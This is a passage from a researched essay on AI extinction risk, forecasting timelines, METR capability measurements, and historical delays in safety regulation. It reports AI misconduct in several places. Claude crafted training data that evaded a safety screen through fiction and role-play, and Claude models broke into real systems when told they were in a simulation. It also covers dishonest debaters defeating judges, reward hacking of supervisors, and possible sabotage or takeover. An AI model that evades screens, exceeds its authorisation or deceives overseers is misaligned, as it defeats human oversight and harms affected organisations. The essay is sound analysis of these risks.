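An obvious remedy is to screen training data for bad behavior. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested a screen similar to one that Anthropic uses. They told a Claude model to write data that would pass the screen and still make a small research model misaligned, and they let Claude practice against the screen. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behavior in fiction and role-play. Researchers can therefore use AI to look for gaps in their defenses before an accident reveals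 them. But the test favored the attacker, and screening is only one of several defenses, so the experiment doesn't show that such data is likely to slip through by chance.

Good behavior can also spread less than developers hope. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, gave an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Around 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind model that had learned to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. After the team trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions properly but would readily write racist poems. Researchers knew that training could go wrong, both here and in the case where a bad lesson about code spread to almost everything, but they had no theory for predicting how far a lesson would spread.

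### What the probabilities refer to

None of these failures amounts to a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the path from an AI hazard to an irreversible outcome into six transitions. The hazard must have serious effects in the real world, the effects must spread widely, and attempts to stop them must fail. The damage must then reach the scale of civilization, efforts to preserve or recover what matters must fail, and the loss must become permanent. Evidence for one transition does not necessarily support the others. If each had a 70 percent chance, given the ones before it, the whole sequence would have a chance of about 12 percent. If an experiment showed that the first transition was certain, this would rise only to about 17 percent. But there are other paths to disaster, and an AI system that can defeat one safeguard may be able to defeat the rest, which would make the later transitions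 more likely.

Most published estimates do not come from an explicit calculation of this kind. The largest survey, by Katja Grace and colleagues, questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Their median estimates of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power ranged from 5 to 10 percent, depending on the wording. In *Whatever the Odds*, Henry (2026) reports that between 38 and 51 percent of them put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more. He adds that critics think the survey's framing encouraged alarming answers.

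Smaller groups and individuals have mostly given higher numbers. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records in prediction contests, estimated 25 percent in 2022. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. The psychologist Steven Pinker, a sceptic about such scenarios, notes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) that the blogger Scott Alexander has given figures between one in five and one in three. The AI Futures Project uses 75 percent in an illustrative case in which development proceeds at full speed. Soares gave the highest figure, 95 percent, in an interview with The Times quoted in *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025).

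| Source | Estimate | Event | Condition or period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5 to 10% (medians) | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Varies with the question |
| Hubinger | Over 10% | Extinction | Within a decade |
| Alexander | 20 to 33% | Extinction caused by AI | None given |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | 25% | Takeover by misaligned AI | By 2100, if no other catastrophe comes first |
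| Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None given |
| AI Futures Project | 75% | Catastrophe | Illustrative case of full-speed development |
| Soares | At least 95% | Extinction | If current trends continue |

These numbers can't be compared directly. A takeover need not kill everyone, so a person could consistently put takeover at 25 percent and extinction at 5. Estimates depend just as much on the conditions they assume. Suppose someone thinks that full-speed development is 60 percent likely and carries a 75 percent risk, and that any slower course carries a 10 percent risk. Their overall estimate is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 49 percent, almost the same as Irving's. MIRI's position in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) is also conditional. MIRI expects extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current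 methods.

One person can give two estimates of AI risk that measure different things. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, as suggesting a 10 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, but also as saying that he actually thinks the risk is more than 50 percent. Hinton has explained that the higher figure is his own judgment, and that he lowers it to allow for colleagues who are less worried. Anyone who averages his lower figure with his colleagues' estimates therefore counts their opinions twice.

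### Irving's case that the answers will come too late

In his TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) argues that the most basic disputes about AI will remain open until it is too late to change course. He says his 50 percent figure is not precise and is meant to show how much is unresolved. He expects people's actions over the next two to ten years to determine the outcome, and he wants a pause in AI development now.

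Irving starts with what AI systems will be able to do. He thinks a superintelligent system would need only four skills to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other agents (*Media Monitor*, 2026). Companies already train AI systems for very similar abilities, because a useful assistant has to write software and make plans. So Irving's doubts are mainly about how such systems will behave and what people will do about them.

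The evidence about behavior comes from systems that people can still supervise. Irving expects an abrupt change once AI does work that its human supervisors can no longer judge. He compares this to training a Go program against a single opponent of fixed strength. The program soon learns tricks that work only on that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong player. A human supervisor's ability is also limited. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is wrong but impresses the supervisor more than any correct answer would. If training picks the highest-rated of ten answers, it will reward such an answer about 1 percent of the time. If it picks from 5,000, it will do so more than 99 percent of the time, even though the supervisor's judgment is no worse.

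Irving accepts that a model with good enough values might help train its successors well, making each generation better than the last, but he thinks small faults might grow instead. He and Amodei disagreed about this at OpenAI around 2018. Amodei thought that a model trained on good behavior would generalize to good behavior as it grew, and Irving trusted generalization less. The argument remains unsettled even though models have improved enormously since then, which is some support for Irving's prediction that it will stay open.

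### Which disputes can experiments settle?

Experiments can already answer some disputed questions, such as whether a model cheats, whether the effects of bad training spread, and whether a particular remedy works. Anthropic tested AI agents as safety researchers on ten known failures, including deception and excessive flattery. The agents found training methods that reduced these failures without making the model less capable, and the best method still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. This is good evidence about failures that researchers can define and measure, but weaker evidence about a system whose mistakes nobody can recognize.

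Researchers can sometimes study even that problem on a small scale. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who had not seen the problems. The researchers hoped that honest debaters would usually win, so that a person could use debates between AI systems to check work beyond their own ability. Barnes fixed several flaws in the rules but found one she could not fix. A dishonest debater could give an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the mistake in it. The honest debater could only say that there must be an error somewhere, which did not persuade the judge. Irving says there is still no good solution. But the experiment revealed a weakness in one way of supervising superintelligence years before anyone had built one, so some answers can come in time.

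Mathematical models can help in the same way. A researcher can assume a system with abilities beyond any human's and try to prove that a method of supervision would still work. According to Irving, nobody can currently prove this for any method in use. Such a proof would depend on its assumptions, but a proof that a method fails in a simple setting would be a good reason not to rely on it in a harder one.

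Experiments are generally better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. Henry quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that examining a model's internal workings can demonstrate misalignment but thinks that "failure to do so tells us little." Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of being misaligned, and a test detects 40 percent of misaligned models without any false alarms. A positive result would show that the model is misaligned, but a negative one would lower the probability only to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5), or 38 percent. Researchers may therefore be able to end the dispute over superintelligence early if it is dangerous, by clearly demonstrating the danger, but if it is safe, the dispute could continue until somebody builds it.

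No safe experiment seems able to settle the dispute over whether a system that could take over would choose to do so. Today's models haven't tried, but Irving points out that they could not have succeeded, and he sees no strong argument that a model which cheats in small ways would behave well once it could do something far larger. An experimenter would have to give the system either a real chance of taking over, which would be dangerous, or a fake one, which it might recognize. A system can also mistake a real situation for a fake one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems after being told that they were in a simulation. More tests of the same kind would not solve the problem. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, its failure rate is probably below 0.3 percent, but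 only in situations like the tests.

Researchers cannot establish in a laboratory how governments and companies would respond to a clear demonstration of danger, although half of the outcome may depend on their response.

### How much does the disagreement prove?

Sceptics can accept much of this and still reject the 50 percent. Irving expects the disputes to stay open because nobody has evidence from systems beyond human ability. That evidence would be missing whether such systems were going to be dangerous or harmless, so the lack of agreement is not evidence of danger. Two possible outcomes also need not be equally likely. Pinker argued in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals and does not bring with it a desire for power. If he is right, the starting probability should be far below one half.

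This is a good objection to deriving a number from disagreement, but Irving also has specific reasons for concern, such as the Go programs and the failed debates. His argument about planning also partly answers Pinker, because a system that doesn't desire power for its own sake could still seek it as a means to another goal. The lack of evidence about systems that exceed human ability is just as much of a problem for anyone confident that the risk is close to zero.

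People may also disagree partly because some have followed the arguments further than others. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers describes the arguments as layers. The bottom layer consists of the objections people think of immediately, the second of the standard replies, the third of the replies to those, and so on. Gowers admits that until recently his own objections came from the bottom layer. In a recorded conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI in January 2025, his main objection was that an AI would need to want something before it could want to kill people. He has since read much more and takes the danger more seriously, but he is still too uncertain to recommend a position. His case suggests that knowing the replies would reduce the disagreement but leave much of it unresolved.

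Gowers also calculates that lowering the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save more than eight million lives on average. That makes a strong case for inexpensive precautions whether the risk is 5 percent or 50. Irving's proposal to pause development would cost far more, so the difference between the two estimates matters a great deal in deciding whether to adopt it.

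## How much time is there?

Irving's range of two to ten years is an informed guess. Measurements of how fast AI systems are improving and forecasts of when they will gain new abilities might narrow that range. Both indicate when AI might be able to do certain kinds of work, but the last chance to prevent a disaster could come before or after that.

### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has skilled people do software and research tasks, times them, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has an even chance of completing. If a model has a horizon of 27 hours, it completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, though it doesn't have to work for that long itself.

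To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. It has the form

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If β is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of just under 7 hours, and 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. A long horizon is therefore compatible with frequent mistakes on short jobs.

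METR's first results, in March 2025, showed that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), a revision with 228 tasks, put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Part of that change came from using different tasks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

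The measurements are also getting harder. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would need 3,200 hours of skilled work. In the January revision, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. A test also stops distinguishing between models when they can do almost everything in it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

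These errors have little effect on the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, models improve by that much in a little over four months, so an error of this size would not shift a forecast date by much.

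### Extending the trend

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow about tenfold in a year. The 27-hour horizon would reach roughly 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027, and 2,000 hours, or about a working year, in autumn 2028. With the older doubling time of seven months, it would be about 89 hours in November 2027 and would not reach 2,000 hours until mid-2030.

The trend may overstate progress because it covers mostly tasks that a computer can mark. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works best where correctness is easy to check. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics. Models did much worse on METR's tests of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked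 models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Results from actual work are weaker too. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in one area. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compares such company data with estimates, based on METR's chart, of the length of tasks that agents can complete with 80 percent success. He calculates that the estimated length is 33 times what agents manage inside OpenAI, and 41 times what they manage at Google.

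A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If performance on real work improved as fast as performance on test tasks, it would lag by only 18 months. Naam argues that the lag is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted. But his benchmark figures are converted from another index. They put the best model's 80 percent horizon at 26.7 hours in September, while METR's new tests in November gave at most 27 hours even for 50 percent success. Some of the gap probably comes from the conversion. The rest is good evidence that a horizon measured on tidy tasks is not the length of job a company can hand over to a model.

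The trend could also understate future progress. Someone who can run a six-month project already has most of the skills for a year-long one, so once models have learned to plan and correct themselves, their horizons might lengthen faster than before. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says that people disagree strongly about this, and that it is unclear what horizon, if any, would amount to full automation of coding.

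Increasing a time horizon by the same multiple is also harder at some points on METR's scale than at others. The statistician William Fithian reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models moved through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, when their progress probably looked faster than it was. They have since kept up that pace in the harder range.

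### AI that speeds up AI research

The main reason the trend might steepen is that AI systems now help build their successors. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

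The estimate relies on an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the central figure is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers the figure to 1.4. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration within a year.

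Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, which makes the finding more credible than a company's own announcement, but it is still one group's interpretation of mostly secret data about one company.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that the company had probably already done so. In an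 amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an earlier warning level, which would mean that Anthropic was late to recognize it.

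Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, notes that a model's capability depends on both training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. Suppose each accounted for half of past progress. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally and only labor increases, a threefold gain takes 3², or nine, times as much labor. After allowing for other assumptions and for the best ideas being used up sooner, Cotra estimates that it takes about ten times as much labor. Anthropic employees informally report a gain of about twelve times, although people may overestimate how much a tool helps them.

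This is still some way from research without people. In September, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, could fully automate AI research.

### How short could the takeoff be?

The takeoff period runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It could be short because the AIs would be doing the research, so every improvement would also make the researchers better. Suppose takeoff requires ten doublings of some measure of capability, and the first takes three months. If every doubling takes equally long, the takeoff lasts 30 months. If each takes 20 percent less time than the one before, it lasts about 13 months. But if good ideas become scarce or experiments run short of compute, so that each doubling takes 10 percent longer than the last, it lasts about 48 months.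 Nobody knows which of these is closest, because AI has never done most of the AI research.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project uses a takeoff of 18 months at full speed as an example, and says the figure is highly uncertain. In February 2026, two of its members gave their own estimates of the time from full coding automation to superintelligence. Eli Lifland expected about two years, and Kokotajlo about one.

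The length of the takeoff matters as well as its start date. If coding automation arrives in 2030 and the takeoff lasts a year, people have four years to prepare, but only one year to study and respond to the systems that worry them most. If it arrives in 2028 and the takeoff lasts three years, the takeoff still ends in 2031, but researchers have three years to examine very capable models.

### How good are dated forecasts?

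In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included subject experts and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in prediction contests. A 2025 follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, checked the forecasts that had come due. On four questions about AI benchmarks and competitions, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10 percent, and the experts about 25 percent. The largest miss was on when an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters' median forecast was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but AI systems reached it in July 2025.

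Kokotajlo's group, by contrast, expected faster progress in 2025 than occurred. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described month-by-month progress to superintelligence in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), two members of the group found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent. At those rates, 12 months of progress in the scenario would take 16 to 18 months. They were grading their own group's work, but they published every prediction and result.

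Others who took rapid progress seriously have erred in both directions. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), he wrote that such progress might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. METR estimated 2.3 hours for GPT-5, which was released that month. Cotra predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's November result was close to her first prediction, although the tests had changed in between.

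| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Olympiad gold in 2035 | 2025 | Ten years too late |
| Experts, 2022 | Olympiad gold in 2030 | 2025 | Five years too late |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on a coding benchmark by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | OpenAI annual revenue of $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |
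| Cotra, January 2026 | 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours in November | Close |

The record of AI forecasts is short and mostly covers tests and revenue, not the arrival of dangerous abilities. In these cases, general forecasters badly underestimated AI, while people known for expecting fast progress expected results somewhat too soon. This is a reason to distrust long forecasts that assume little change, but also to add some months to the most aggressive ones.

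Forecasts have changed a lot recently. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August he gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher, one that a company would rather rely on alone than have the best human researchers working without AI, would arrive before 2029. After METR's assessment, every forecaster in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expected this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 between 35 and 65 percent.

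Their main reason was that METR's figures imply a speed-up due to AI of about 1.7 times, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Three months before, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. Either that model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high. If the figure of 1.4 for all developers is more accurate and AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration, the speed-up due to AI is only about 1.3. In any case, a date that moves by a year or more in three months should be treated as uncertain by at least that much.

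OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks of a few days, and that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI benefits from looking successful, but it also has the money and staff to pursue this target.

The odds in the race described earlier depend heavily on which of these forecasts is right. Suppose that the point of no return comes when AI beats top experts at virtually everything, that the chance of such AI arriving stays constant over time until it does, and that a safeguard takes six years on average. If there is an even chance of such AI within 13 months, the safeguard has a 21 percent chance of coming first. If there is an even chance within four years, the safeguard's chance rises to 49 percent.

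### The case for decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, think such calculations measure the wrong thing. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products and from adoption, when people and organizations change how they work. A technology's effects depend on all three stages, but benchmarks mostly measure progress in methods, and adoption is usually the slowest stage.

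Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners at first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and gained little. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had rebuilt factories around many small motors and workers had learned new ways of organizing production. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar delay with AI. They note that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by 2024, but it was involved in at most a few percent of working hours.

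Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A widely sold program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious. Some knowledge also comes only from acting in the world. A faster computer doesn't make patients in a drug trial recover sooner, and self-driving cars needed many years of driving on real roads.

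Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. A system that is good at planning can't run a power grid unless somebody gives it control, and an operator would normally want to see it work reliably in smaller jobs first. People can use AI tools themselves, so they need not fall hopelessly behind. Narayanan and Kapoor think society will have decades to adapt and should use that time to build resilience instead of taking drastic measures against a superintelligence that may never come.

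The results on real work support an important part of the argument. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that lead its capability index. Even a much better model would have to fit into organizations that change slowly.

Slow adoption gives people more time to deal with dangers that arise only when AI is put to use. These include mass unemployment, the gradual transfer of public decisions to machines, and many of the disruptions in Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe. Governments can watch these problems develop in one industry or country before they spread. The extra time is useful only if people can still reverse what they have adopted. Kokotajlo's scenario, in which profits create political opposition to any slowdown, is a reason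 to doubt that they always can.

Misuse is different because it doesn't need wide adoption. Hospitals may take twenty years to change their procedures, but a group that wants to attack them needs only a capable model and enough skill to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the defenses against this outside the model, for example in better computer security and controls on dangerous biological materials. These may work, but defenders may also be slow to adopt them.

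The argument is weakest for dangers inside a laboratory. An AI company can use a new model for its own research months before release, without waiting for regulators or for other industries to reorganize. OpenAI says that its researchers now use coding agents throughout the day. Before the public knew that a model existed, a foreign government could steal it, or the model, if misaligned, could sabotage the training of its successor. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that AI research has its own bottlenecks, such as experiments, and that a brilliant system in a laboratory still lacks power outside it. But the Claude models that broke into organizations' real systems during tests had been given no role in those organizations. A government could therefore have decades to help workers adapt to AI, but only a year or two to decide what companies may do with models they have not released.

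## How long do safeguards take?

People respond to a danger in four stages. They notice it, agree that it is real, decide what to do, and put a safeguard to work. The first stage ends with a credible public warning. The second ends when people with the power to act accept the warning, which is harder to date. The third ends with a binding decision. The fourth ends when the safeguard starts to reduce the harm, which can be long after a law takes effect.

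The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) follows fourteen hazards through these stages, including asbestos and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. In both cases, harm followed exposure so slowly that decades of damage were already unavoidable before anyone could have acted.

### Ozone

From about 1930, manufacturers put stable gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. The danger went unnoticed for more than forty years, until the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in June 1974 that these gases could rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light.

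Agreement to limit CFCs took at least another eleven years, and the evidence did not build steadily. According to NJIT's chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*, the US National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual ozone loss of 5 to 9 percent in 1982, then lowered this to 2 to 4 percent in February 1984. Eight months later, a British group led by Joe Farman detected a 40 percent loss over Antarctica. In March 1985, before Farman published, governments signed a convention on research but could not agree to limit CFCs. The cause of the loss remained uncertain until expeditions in 1986 and 1987 found reactive chlorine over Antarctica, according to NOAA's *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer*. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFC production. Rich countries had almost stopped making CFCs by 1996.

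*The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021) calculates that if the world had started replacing CFCs in 1975, with substances and methods that were mostly available then, the ozone layer would have recovered about 20 years sooner. The peak level of ozone-destroying chlorine over the poles would have been about 30 percent lower. But the Antarctic ozone hole would still have formed, because the main CFCs stay in the air for 50 to 100 years and, by the time of the first warning, companies had already released too much to prevent it.

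### Asbestos

Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter in the European agency's book, traces what followed. In 1906 a doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom, but nobody checked this. The doctor also said factories were now more careful about dust, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. Further official inquiries in 1912 and 1917 found too little evidence to act, although by 1918 insurers in North America were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

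Agreement came in 1930, when a government study found lung scarring in 66 percent of people who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more. Britain introduced dust rules within a year, but the authorities brought only two prosecutions under them before 1969. The same stages then began again with each new disease. Researchers linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a rare and usually fatal cancer, in 1960, and most experts accepted the link by 1964. Britain did not ban all asbestos until 1998.

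Gee and Greenberg blame part of the delay on the "latency lacuna." The diseases took 10 to 40 years to appear. By the time a study found harm, factories had become less dusty, so their owners could say the conditions that caused it no longer existed. Nobody could prove them wrong for another few decades. AI developers can give a similar answer whenever researchers finish studying a model that a newer one has replaced, although the lag is months instead of decades.

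A study for Greenpeace estimated that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993, it would have prevented 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims.

### American dams

In February 1972 a coal company's dam at Buffalo Creek in West Virginia failed and killed 125 people. In June a flood in South Dakota broke another dam and killed about 230 people. In August Congress passed a law directing the Army Corps of Engineers to inspect most of the country's dams. The first three stages went quickly because engineers had published a model inspection law two years earlier.

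But the inspections did not begin until 1978. *Dam Safety* (Simmons, 1977), a briefing for Congress that was updated until 1980, reports that the White House budget office refused the Corps $5 million to start the inspections and said that inspection was the states' job. Congress did not provide the money either. The Teton dam failed in 1976, and in November 1977 the Kelly Barnes dam in Georgia collapsed onto a Bible college and killed 39 people. President Carter ordered inspections 26 days later. In the first year, inspectors found that 345 of 1,793 dams were unsafe, including 26 that needed emergency action.

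In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan use American dams as an example of safety rules that came only after disasters. They date the first federal safety procedures for federally owned dams to 1978. Simmons's account of the 1972 law, which mainly covered other dams, adds that even a law passed after a disaster may not be enough.

| Case | Warning | Agreement | Binding decision | Safeguard at work | Years from warning |
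|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1974 | 1985 to 1987 | 1987 | 1996, production nearly ended in rich countries | 22 |
| Asbestos in Britain | 1898 | 1930 | 1931, dust rules; 1998, ban | 1999, ban in force | 101 |
| US dams | 1970 | 1972 | 1972 | 1978, first inspections | 8 |

The dates depend on what counts as a warning. If the warning was the 1928 dam disaster in California, which killed hundreds of people, the American response took 50 years.

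### What made some responses faster

The quickest part of the ozone response was the end of CFC spray cans. They accounted for about 58 percent of CFC sales in 1976, and North America had eliminated nearly all of them by 1978, four years after the warning. Other propellants were available, and few people cared which one a spray can used. Other uses changed quickly once governments had committed. By January 1988, after a year of research, AT&T and Bell Laboratories had a cleaning fluid that could replace half the use of one CFC. That May, American food packers agreed to phase out another within a year. So governments didn't need a substitute for every use before they committed.

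Having substitutes was not enough for asbestos. Gee and Greenberg say that alternatives existed for most uses by the 1970s, but the industry's cartels held them back, and the low price of asbestos did not include the cost of the diseases it caused. The European Environment Agency concludes from its case studies that a lack of political will seems to have mattered even more than a lack of trusted information.

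Preparation also helped. Carter could act within a month of the Kelly Barnes disaster because Congress had set aside $15 million that August and White House staff had been drafting plans since July. Luck helped too. Farman, who found the ozone hole, wrote in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that the world had escaped "by good fortune rather than good judgement".

AI has some of these advantages, since only a few companies build the most capable models, and people can write rules and test plans before an emergency. But AI has no equivalent of a harmless propellant, because the programming skill that helps an attacker break into a computer is also what customers pay for.

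These cases are a biased sample. The European Environment Agency chose hazards that turned out to be real and that people responded to late, so false alarms and quick successes are missing. Suppose societies deal with 12 of 20 hazards in 3 years each and with the other 8 in 30 years each. The average is about 14 years, but a book about the late ones would suggest 30. The agency also acknowledges that most of its authors had taken part in the events and had strong views. Farman wrote the ozone chapter, and Greenberg had helped set up the first register of mesothelioma cases. The sample is also biased in the other direction, because a hazard that people have still not dealt with has no response time to count. The cases are better evidence of where delays occur than of how long a typical response takes.

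### The timetable of AI laws

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, without specific rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators added them later, and the law entered into force in August 2024. Developers of general-purpose models had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2, 2026, which was 63 months after the proposal. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (The Next Web, August 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

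American states were quicker. California's governor vetoed a first bill in September 2024 and signed a narrower one, SB 53, a year later. It took effect in January 2026, less than two years after legislators introduced the first bill. New York's RAISE Act took about 22 months from introduction to its effective date.

| Law | Signed or adopted | Takes effect | Main provisions for developers of advanced models |
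|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2024 | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | Risk assessment, inspection, limits on sale |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits |

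*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives the dates and duties in the state laws, except for the Illinois audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes those audits in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

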